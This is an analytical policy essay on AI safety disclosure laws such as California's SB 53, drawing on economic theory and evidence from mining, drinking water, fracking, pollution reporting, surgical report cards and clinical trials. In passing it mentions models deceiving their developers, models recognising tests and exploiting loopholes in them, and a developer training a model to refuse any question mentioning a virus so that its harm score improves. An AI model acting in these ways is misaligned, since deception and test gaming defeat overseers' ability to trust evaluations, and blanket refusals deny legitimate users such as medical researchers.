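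This is a simple version of a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises its main result, which is that the higher the cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before it discloses. At a cost of 25, only the developer with 90 would publish. Verrecchia later showed that more precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding it does the firm more damage. AI evaluations are often imprecise, so developers can withhold them with less damage. The decision also depends on what outsiders assume about silent developers. If they had assumed from the start that any silent developer scored 30, the developer with 50 would have disclosed, because its score minus the 15-point cost would still be 35.

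A firm can profit from withholding information even when publishing it is free. Hotz and Xiao model two firms whose products differ in quality and in another feature that is a matter of taste. If buyers learn that both products are good, they may see them as interchangeable and choose on price, which forces both firms to charge less. Two AI developers, one popular with programmers and the other with writers, might similarly prefer that customers not compare their safety too closely.

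Disclosure can also be risky when a firm does not know what its audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. For example, a test result showing that a model is excellent at finding software flaws would attract a security company but alarm a regulator.

The problem most relevant to AI arises when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption to explain why managers withhold news even when it would not help their rivals. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the simple example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can say nothing and look like one whose test was inconclusive.

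In an example with eight developers, two have each of the four true scores (90, 70, 50 and 30), and only one of each pair has run the test. At first nobody publishes and outsiders assume a score of 60, so the tested developers with 90 and 70 publish. Of the six that stay silent, four have no result and true scores that average 60, while the other two know they scored 50 and 30. The six average about 53, so the tested developer with 50 prefers to stay silent, and unravelling stops. Outsiders also assume about 53 for the developer that scored 30, even though it has not lied.

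All of this assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, and the informed players predicted this fairly accurately. The paper concludes, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, that market forces may not be enough unless buyers get fast and precise feedback on their mistakes after each transaction.

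Investors and regulators, who read disclosures for a living, may make the same mistake as laboratory players. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a stock market in which prices do not fully reflect what investors could infer from a company's silence, and finds that managers then feel less pressure to disclose and disclose less. People also get particularly poor feedback on their assumptions about catastrophic risk. A customer who wrongly assumes that a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons will probably never find out.

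The table shows how these problems change the example. The last row assumes that outsiders never revise their first guess of 60.

| Situation | Scores published | How outsiders rate a silent developer | How far they overrate the developer with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and outsiders are sceptical | 90, 70, 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 15 points | 90, 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Publishing costs 25 points | 90 | 50 | 20 |
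| Half the developers have not tested | 90, 70 | About 53 | About 23 |
| Outsiders are too trusting | 90, 70 | 60 | 30 |

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable items. A sceptical buyer can assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported, but still does not learn how bad the omitted items are. A developer that condenses months of testing into a short summary can likewise report only its most favourable results.

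### What a legal duty can and cannot fix

At best, unravelling leads developers to disclose the information that buyers reward. If buyers care about deleted files and not about pathogens, competition will push developers to publish their results on deleted files. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the people who hold information should not be left to decide whether to disclose it, because disclosure can benefit society as well as the parties involved. For frontier AI, this is a better argument for a mandate than any of the failures above, since it would hold even if every buyer were perfectly sceptical.

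A mandate works best when a developer has a clear result and would rather not publish it. The developers with 50 and 30 must publish even though they lose 15 points by doing so, and nobody has to interpret their silence. Hotz and Xiao's two firms can no longer protect their prices by withholding information from customers. Developers still lose out, so the law is worthwhile only if the public gains more than the developers lose. According to the California report, the paperwork should be cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. If the main loss comes from rivals learning something valuable, confidential disclosure avoids most of it, but then customers and outside researchers cannot act on the information.

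A mandate does much less about missing information. A duty to publish results does not affect a developer that has none, and it may discourage a developer that expects a bad score from running the test. To close this gap, the law must also require the test or give someone the power to check whether it took place. Developers could also still publish selective summaries, as they can under SB 53.

A mandate also cannot make vague claims meaningful. Grossman's argument covers only statements that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because nobody has defined "best". The claim "our safeguards are robust" is closer to the doctor's. Grossman suggests that when buyers cannot check quality directly, sellers can offer a warranty, as carmakers do against breakdowns. This might work for ordinary software faults,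 but no company could honour a warranty against a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The California report also argues that disclosure is useful even if nobody reacts to it right away. It starts from what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate early have little evidence and may choose useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Requiring disclosure lets them act early, before they know which restrictions are needed, and produces some of the evidence for choosing them.

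This is the reasoning behind the "trust but verify" bargain that SB 53 adopted. The California report's main example of the danger of trusting without verifying is ExxonMobil, whose scientists had predicted global warming fairly accurately by the 1980s while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Policymakers could have made better decisions if they had seen the company's research. Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment accept this reasoning and say that more American AI law should follow SB 53.

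The California report acknowledges critics' fear of "transparency washing", in which governments pursue disclosure but nothing of substance changes. Its account of tobacco shows how this can happen. Cigarette companies lobbied for a single mild warning on each packet instead of stronger ones, and weaker federal rules then overrode states' attempts to do more.

SB 53 is a reduced version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the earlier bill would have required safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 dropped all of these requirements. Some of these cuts may not have reduced safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier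 to open-source development. But a disclosure law can let legislators feel that they have dealt with a problem when they have only required companies to report on it.

Illinois and New York have so far gone further than California's version. Both have adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has brought back the yearly audit. This is some evidence against the critics, though it does not show that SB 53's disclosures persuaded anyone, since New York's original bill predates them. The danger is greater at the federal level, where Congress could pass a disclosure law that also overrides stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that disclosure might reveal an imminent catastrophe to officials who have no legal power to stop it. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend dangerous models would partly address this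 problem.

To counter transparency washing, the California report recommends publishing as much as possible, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can press for action, and planning in advance how the government will use what it learns. SB 53 does only part of this. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes in the law to the legislature, whereas an earlier proposal would have let the Attorney General write rules directly. Because the yearly incident summaries are anonymised, legislators will find it hard to tell whether the incidents are spread across the industry or come mostly from one developer.

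## Has compulsory disclosure improved safety in other industries?

Disclosure laws have improved safety in some industries, typically by a tenth to a third on the measures researchers used. In others, much of the reported improvement may not have been real, and in one well-studied case the law probably harmed patients. These industries differ from AI in many ways, but researchers have been able to compare firms in them that had to disclose with firms that did not.

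The better studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at the companies a new law covers and by 8% at similar companies it doesn't cover. Better equipment or a weaker economy may explain the 8%, so researchers credit the law with the other 12 percentage points. This assumes that injuries would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether injuries changed at the same rate in both groups in the years before the law.

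### Mine safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these owners must also announce it within four business days.

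*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines belonging to companies covered by the disclosure law with 23,533 belonging to other owners, using records from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries that caused a week's absence, permanent disability or death fell by about 13%. But output per hour worked at the covered coal mines also fell, by 7.1%, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

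The federal mine safety agency had been posting all of this information online since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection. But the database was hard to use because it often named a subsidiary as the owner, and no list showed every mine that a parent company controlled. The financial reports added up the figures for each company and showed them to investors who would not have visited the agency's website. Senior executives also had to sign the reports.

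Share prices fit this explanation. Before the law, they barely moved in the five trading days after an inspector declared an imminent danger. After the law, they fell by 0.7% on average, though the difference is only weakly significant. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment.

If publicity alone can have this effect, where a disclosure appears may matter as much as what it contains. An AI developer's 200-page system card is public in the way the mine database was. A short standard summary in a document that business customers or investors already read might do more to change behaviour.

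The comparison with AI is also weaker because the citations came from government inspectors, who visit every underground mine at least four times a year. The study therefore measures what publicity adds to a strict inspection regime, which frontier AI does not have.

Christensen and colleagues tested whether public anger after the explosion could have pushed well-known companies to improve even without the disclosure rule. They looked at 2006, when another disaster led to a law covering every mine, and found that both groups of owners responded alike. Inspectors' hesitation to write citations that would end up in a financial report would not explain why minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, also fell. Public companies also did not improve their records by selling off more of their most dangerous mines.

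The study does not show whether the law made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely. The paper cites a count of only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, which is too few to compare. A company could prevent many broken bones without making an explosion any less likely.

### Drinking-water reports

Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to send or offer their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). The larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30% to 44% as a result, and their severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

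Because a single state might be unusual, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) repeated the analysis with 46,900 utilities nationwide in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*. They matched utilities on either side of the law's size thresholds. For example, a utility with more than 500 customers had to publish its report, perhaps in a local newspaper, while a smaller one only had to supply it on request. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Mailing the report or posting it online had little additional effect that they could measure reliably.

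The reason this worked is unclear. Nearly all the utilities are local monopolies, so unhappy customers cannot switch. Political pressure might be expected to have a stronger effect in richer or more politically engaged places, but the effect did not vary with customers' income, education or voting. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that preparing the reports led managers to improve their procedures, although they had no data to test this. If they are right, mandatory disclosure could help even when hardly anyone reads the reports. That would be encouraging for AI, since few members of the public will ever read a risk assessment.

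The data are seriously incomplete. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76% of health violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but only 16% of failures to monitor or report. Earlier research in Massachusetts also found utilities sampling their water in ways that avoided detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the sampling records were on paper and covered more than 46,000 utilities. Some of the 33% could therefore come from utilities getting better at avoiding detection rather than from cleaner water.

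They did test for one kind of cheating and found no sign of it. Chlorine kills bacteria but also produces chemicals that may cause cancer, so a utility could reduce the violations that customers fear most by causing others that worry them less. However, the Transparency Policy Project, a research group, found little improvement over the years in the reports' scope, quality or use.

### Fracking and trade secrets

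The fracking study is probably the strongest evidence in favour of disclosure, because the companies did not control the measurements. Fracking extracts oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Between 2010 and 2015, several US states began requiring operators to file a form for each new well with its location, the operator's name and the chemicals used. Many people doubted that this would make drilling cleaner. *Internalizing Externalities* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) mentions two of their reasons: most states exempted trade secrets, and there were no penalties for missing or incorrect reports.

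Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used water measurements instead of relying on the forms. They collected 325,351 readings from streams, rivers and lakes in 16 states between 2006 and 2019 and looked for four salts abundant in fracking wastewater. They compared areas with fracked wells to nearby areas without them, before and after each state's rule began. Because the states acted at different times, a single national event such as a fall in the oil price is unlikely to explain the result.

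Concentrations of the salts fell by 9% to 14%, although the drop in bromide was generally not statistically significant. New wells usually produce a spike in these salts three to six months after drilling starts, and the spikes shrank by 22%. Spills also became less frequent in the four states with usable records. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from running them more cleanly. The effect on health is less clear, because earlier work by the same researchers had found concentrations well below toxic levels even before the improvement.

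Bonetti and colleagues also traced how the forms led to cleaner water. After the rules began, local newspapers ran more stories on fracking's environmental effects, campaign groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved most where a local newspaper or environmental group already existed. It also improved more in states with shorter filing deadlines, and it improved further each time the website holding the forms became easier to search.

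The improvement happened even though most of the forms were incomplete. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of forms withholding at least one chemical's identity rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. Bonetti and colleagues estimated a larger improvement in states that made the trade secret exemption harder to obtain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

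The exemption probably did little damage because campaigners mainly needed to know who was drilling and where. The pollution came from spilled wastewater, and operators could prevent spills without revealing which chemicals they used. The secrecy did hinder toxicologists, who cannot study a chemical they cannot identify. In AI, developers may redact the detail that matters most, such as which version of a model they tested.

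Households also seem to have treated secrecy as a bad sign. According to Chicago Booth's *Bottled water*, purchases of bottled water rose by an average of 13% in fracking counties. The increase was greatest where companies fully disclosed highly toxic chemicals, and about as large where they claimed trade secrets. Households behaved more like the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's theory than the trusting players in the laboratory experiments, perhaps because the forms showed plainly that something was missing.

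### Pollution that companies estimate themselves

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is the best-known American disclosure scheme. More than 21,000 industrial sites report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases to the air fell sharply, but researchers have no figures from before the scheme began. Bonetti and colleagues describe the evidence on its effects as mixed and say that changes are difficult to attribute to disclosure.

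Some of the reported fall may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural sets of figures about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often depart from this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not show the expected decline from low digits to high ones, although the monitor readings did.

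A company can also report less pollution by changing how it estimates its emissions. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call these "paper" changes and add that some manufacturers may have switched to more toxic chemicals that were not on the list. They still judge that the scheme reduced harmful releases overall.

Reported figures can also be too high. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. ProPublica reporters found that the figures were wrong because Boeing had counted chromium it bought as released, although most of it ended up on aircraft or in filters.

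The EPA says its yearly checks focus on the largest increases and decreases, and its staff had asked the factory about its data. The inquiry ended when the factory replied that the data were accurate. For four years, a government website showed an apparent public health emergency, and nobody reacted. When ProPublica contacted the 200 sites that seemed to pose the highest cancer risk, 109 responded, and 29% of those found errors in their reports. The EPA does not require most sites to measure their chimney emissions, and it almost always imposes penalties for failing to report, seldom for reporting a wrong number.

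### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill each patient was. A surgeon could improve a poor rating by operating better, or by turning away patients who looked likely to die. The adjustment was supposed to remove the incentive to turn patients away, but a surgeon can notice risks that the formula leaves out.

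Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They followed everyone who might have needed surgery, including those who never had it. They had to, because a hospital can lower the death rate on its report card by turning away its sickest patients, even if more people die overall.

Dranove and his co-authors found that after the report cards were published, the typical patient chosen for bypass surgery in the two states was healthier than before, which suggests that surgeons had grown choosier. Severely ill patients became more likely to reach hospitals suited to them, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end a few years after publication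 began, so they could not tell whether hospitals later learned to operate more safely.

A crude measure can distort behaviour even when nobody lies. An AI developer under pressure to publish a low rate of harmful answers could train its model to refuse any question that mentions a virus. This would improve the developer's score but deprive medical researchers of a useful tool.

### Clinical trials and the discipline of saying it first

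Medical researchers could once measure several outcomes, see which one had improved and present that one as the point of the trial. Registration requires them to name the main outcome publicly before they have results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become the norm, only 2 did.

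This probably reflects more honest reporting, though it looks disappointing for medicine. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, and without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main result.

The study is small, however, and has no comparison group. Ordinary heart treatment improved over the same decades, which would make it harder for any new drug to show a benefit. Other standards for reporting trials also became stricter.

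Registration did much less to make researchers publish afterwards. US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) found that, of more than 4,200 trials due to report, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government had not imposed any. Few rules are easier to check than a deadline for posting results, so this record is a bad sign for AI laws whose breaches are harder to spot.

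### What the successful cases have in common

Fung and colleagues separate a disclosure rule's effects from its effectiveness. The surgeons' report cards had a large effect on whom surgeons treated, but they were not effective, because patients ended up worse off. For a rule to be effective, people must notice the information, understand it and act on it. The organisation must then notice their reaction and respond by becoming safer, rather than by improving its figures some other way.

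Their example of a rule that passes every step is Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. Since 1997 restaurants have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with an A and fell at those with a C, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. However, Christensen and colleagues cite evidence of a slight distortion in the grading, with inspectors becoming more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary.

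Their example of failure is several states' requirement that hospitals disclose medical errors. Experts disagreed over which bad outcomes counted as errors, and patients rarely had a choice of hospital in an emergency. Few people were present when a mistake occurred, so hospitals could easily leave it out of their reports.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen such policies and found that they are more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had organised groups representing the people who used the information, and they benefited at least some of the firms that disclosed. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution* lists some of the book's other conditions, including measures of performance that people can agree on and users who are willing and able to make better choices. The problems with the Toxics Release Inventory suggest that such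 policies also need an independent source to check the figures against.

| Disclosure | Measurable outcome | Comparable between firms? | Who could act | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Hygiene score | Yes, on one checklist | Diners | Government inspectors |
| Mine safety records | Citations and injuries | Yes, per hour of inspection or work | Investors and executives | Inspectors for citations, mines for injuries |
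| Drinking-water reports | Violations of health standards | Yes, under the same federal limits | Utility managers, since customers could not switch | Utilities and states |
| Fracking forms | Salts in local water | Between areas, but not between single operators | Local press and campaigners | Mostly public monitoring stations |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds released | Only if firms estimate in the same way | Neighbours, press and investors | Mostly the companies |
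| Surgeons' report cards | Deaths after surgery | Only as far as the adjustment for illness works | Patients and their doctors | Hospitals |

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI does worst on the first condition, a measurable outcome. The state laws mainly concern catastrophes, which are so rare that most years may have none. Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and that a disclosure law halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Because these chances are so close, legislators could learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the law had worked.

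Because disasters are rare, it makes sense to count more common events that tend to precede them, as aviation regulators do with near misses. SB 53 is badly designed for this because most of its reportable incidents require that someone has already been harmed. The yearly count will probably be close to zero, although reports of models deceiving their developers could provide useful data over time. The EU's broader reporting duties should give regulators more data.

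Such counts are still hard to interpret, because a developer that monitors its models closely will catch more deception than one that hardly looks, and so may appear more dangerous. It is also unclear which warning signs predict catastrophe. In mining, citations and injuries fell together, which is some evidence that avoiding citations makes miners safer, but nobody can yet check whether AI developers with better safety scores cause fewer disasters.

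Disclosure could work better for everyday harms such as deleted files, because there would be thousands of cases to count, but the state frontier laws do not cover these harms.

AI developers' disclosures are hard to compare, but regulators could largely fix this. A citation means much the same at any coal mine, whereas each AI developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy for their models, so even one company's scores are hard to compare from year to year. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries will make the documents easier to collect, but two developers can still fill them with results from different tests. A regulator could require a small set of common tests alongside the developer's own, though developers would then have an incentive to train for them. An easier step, modeled on clinical trials, would be to have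 developers register which tests they will run, and what result would worry them, before they start.

The laws will also be hard to study because there are so few developers. Christensen and colleagues had a comparison group of more than 20,000 mines that were not covered. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and SB 53 covered all the American ones at once. Researchers could compare them with developers just below the revenue threshold or with Chinese companies, but these differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to trust.

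AI seems to meet the third condition, that users can act on what is disclosed, better than market pressure alone would suggest. Water utilities improved even though their customers could not switch suppliers, and fracking operators improved even though the people living nearby were mostly not their customers. In both cases, however, the information concerned a particular place. A resident could learn that a named company was drilling near her house and join a local group. Most people have no such local stake in a model's biological-weapons score, so AI will depend more on specialist journalists, nonprofits and regulators to turn disclosures into pressure on developers.

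The fourth condition, an independent check, depends on whether the developer has released the model. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without relying on the company's account, much as Bonetti and colleagues could sample a river. They can discover that a supposedly robust safeguard fails, but they usually cannot test the model without its safeguards, which is often the best way to learn what it can do.

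Before a model is released, most outsiders need the developer's permission to examine it, and even Illinois's auditors will check only compliance. For a model that a company uses only internally, American regulators will mostly have just the company's word that its figures are right, as EPA staff did when they called Boeing.

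## Can a duty to disclose results lead developers to test less?

In theory it can, because a company that must publish whatever it knows about its product's dangers can lawfully avoid bad news by not looking for it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for consumer goods. There is less evidence from AI. Developers have shortened or dropped some safety tests, but the best-documented cuts came before any of the frontier disclosure laws applied, so those laws probably didn't cause them.

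### How a disclosure law can make ignorance pay

Suppose a developer has a new model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The model will earn 100 if outsiders know it is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 60 if they know that nobody has tested it. A test costs 10 and always gives the right answer. The developer may withhold the result but may not lie about it.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and outsiders assume that a silent developer has not tested. A silent developer then earns 60. One that tests can publish a good result and earn 100, or hide a bad one and earn 60. That averages 80, or 70 after paying for the test, so every developer tests. Outsiders then realise that a silent developer must be hiding a bad result, and it earns only 20. Developers still test, because they earn 50 on average after paying for the test. They would rather save the 10 it costs, but outsiders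 would not believe a developer that said it had not tested.

Now suppose a law requires developers to publish any test results they have but doesn't require them to test. If they all obey, a silent developer can't have tested, so staying silent earns 60 again. Testing still earns 50, so the developer skips the test and saves the 10.

| Rule | What outsiders assume about silence | Earnings if it tests | Earnings if it does not |
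|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, at first | The model is untested | 70 | 60 |
| Voluntary disclosure, once outsiders catch on | The model is dangerous | 50 | 20 |
| Compulsory disclosure, optional testing | The model is untested | 50 | 60 |

Because of the law, the public can believe a developer that says "we have not tested it". The public learns whether each model is safe through unravelling when disclosure is voluntary, but learns nothing when it is compulsory. Developers are 10 better off under compulsory disclosure, so an industry might have reason to welcome such a law.

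This depends on whether the government can catch developers that hide results. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a paper from the FTC's economics bureau, points out that a firm can always claim it never ran the test. If developers can easily get away with that lie, outsiders will go back to distrusting those that report no results.

Whether developers test also depends on what outsiders expect. Golding found that several levels of testing can be stable in the same market when disclosure is voluntary. In the example, this happens if the test costs 30. Developers test if outsiders expect them to, because testing then earns 30 and silence earns 20. If outsiders expect no testing, nobody tests, because testing earns only 50 and silence earns 60. The habit of publishing safety results with each new model may therefore be fairly fragile, since a developer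 has less to lose by skipping a test once its rivals have stopped.

### What economists assumed, and where they disagree

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described the paradox that a seller will leave its product untested only if disclosure is compulsory. They also questioned whether information always benefits buyers. If firms can test only after deciding how much to produce, the answer in their simplest case depends on people's tastes. When extra money is worth more to someone who owns a good product, buyers and firms both prefer that nobody knows the quality.

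Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to compulsory disclosure. He distinguished information that makes something more valuable from mere foreknowledge. In the AI example, a test that only moves customers from one developer to another costs society 10 and brings no benefit, while a test that lets someone repair the model may be well worth the money. Shavell concluded that sellers spend too much on gathering information when disclosure is voluntary, and that they should have to disclose what they find.

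Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less settled answer and traced the difference to assumptions in earlier work. Matthews and Postlewaite had assumed that testing is free, and Shavell's earlier paper had assumed that firms capture the whole benefit of better information. Firms that capture only part of it will usually test too little when disclosure is compulsory. With a straight-line demand curve, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Letting firms hide bad results gives them another reason to test, which can make up for some of the shortfall.

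In their model, firms still have some reason to test under compulsory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Let *h* be the harm that buyers expect, π(*h*) the firm's resulting profit, and E an average over the possible levels of harm. A test is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), the average profit with the risk known minus the profit at the average risk. This is more than zero, but always less than a test is worth under voluntary disclosure, where a firm can hide a bad result and buyers distrust a firm that discloses nothing. The reason to test disappears in the AI example only because 60 is halfway between 20 and 100.

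Polinsky and Shavell use two numerical examples to show that either rule can be better for society. In both, nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, and the product causes each buyer harm worth either 4 or 6. A test costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the others. Social welfare is the product's value to buyers minus the harm and the costs of production and testing.

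| | Harm is usually low (4 in 80% of cases) | Harm is usually high (4 in 25% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, compulsory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test | Those with cheap tests, under both rules | Those with cheap tests, under voluntary disclosure only |
| Social welfare, compulsory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.150 |
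| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When harm is usually low, the same firms test whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary, so making it voluntary only lets them hide bad results. When harm is usually high, no firm tests under compulsory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure is then slightly better, entirely because some firms discover and announce that their products are safer than buyers feared.

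That is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure of catastrophic AI risks. People who might die in a pandemic gain nothing when a safe AI model finds more customers. They need to hear about the dangers that testing finds. But less testing would also harm them more than it would in Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, which assumes that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns the risk, whereas an AI developer that finds a danger can often do something about it.

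The chance to repair a model also gives developers a reason to test. If the developer in the example can make a dangerous model safe for 30, testing brings in 75 on average even when disclosure is compulsory, compared with 60 for not testing. Testing is more profitable as long as the repair costs less than 60. Developers are therefore most tempted not to test for dangers that are expensive to fix. Hacking ability may be one of these, because it is hard to separate from the coding skill that customers pay for.

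Developers may also have a good idea of a formal test's result before they run it, as Anthropic did from early signs during the training of Mythos Preview. Developers that already suspect a bad result have the most to gain from not confirming it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that when sellers start out knowing more than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result and voluntary disclosure can be better.

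### Ways to keep developers testing

The most direct remedy is to require developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would not reduce testing if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. In the published version, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give two American examples of incomplete testing rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for how poisonous the smoke is. Golding adds that compulsory testing can encourage firms to make better products, and that whether it is worthwhile depends on how the improvement compares with the cost of the tests.

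A developer can also run a required test badly. Suppose a cheap test costs 2 and detects only half of dangerous models. A model that passes has a two-in-three chance of being safe, so outsiders who know which test was run value it at about 73. The developer earns 58 on average from the cheap test, compared with 50 from the thorough one. If outsiders mistake the cheap test for the thorough one, the developer earns 78. A law that requires "an evaluation" without setting a standard would therefore favour the cheap test even when outsiders know which test was run, and would favour it much more when they don't.

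It is difficult to set that standard for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer can therefore honestly meet a detailed testing requirement and still miss a harmful capability.

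Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation do not care what the tests found, so the firm gains nothing by hiding the results. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary and compulsory disclosure then have the same effect. But strict liability does not guarantee enough testing. In the AI example, suppose a dangerous model causes 80 in harm. An untested model sells for 100 and leads to an average payout of 40, so the developer keeps 60, more than the 50 it would keep after testing. It will test only if it can use the result, for instance to repair the model. Under negligence law, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing, and Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusions as with no liability. In a catastrophe, even strict liability is limited by what the developer can afford to pay.

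Governments could also penalise developers for selling untested models. In the example, the expected penalty would have to exceed 10, so if regulators caught one untested model in four, the fine would have to exceed 40. SB 53 has no such general penalty, and its penalty for breaking a framework does not cover tests that the developer never promised in the framework.

Larger penalties for hiding results may not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies sellers who must compensate buyers if they are caught withholding what they knew. As the compensation or the chance of being caught rises, sellers disclose less often, probably because buyers will pay more for a product whose seller has disclosed nothing if they expect compensation when it turns out badly. Fines paid to a state, as under SB 53, should not have this effect,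 because customers do not receive the money.

Confidential disclosure makes a bad result less damaging to the developer. In the example, a developer that reports bad results only to a regulator faces the same market as under voluntary disclosure, so it gains from testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside evaluators working inside a company, suggests that developers may be more willing to host them if the findings stay private. But the public then cannot judge whether the company fixed what the evaluators found.

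But that changes if the regulator blocks every model it knows to be dangerous. Outsiders can then infer that any model on sale without a published result is untested, and such a model earns 60. A developer that tests earns only 40 on average, because half of the time it has nothing to sell. A power to suspend dangerous models, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, could therefore discourage testing unless the law also requires it.

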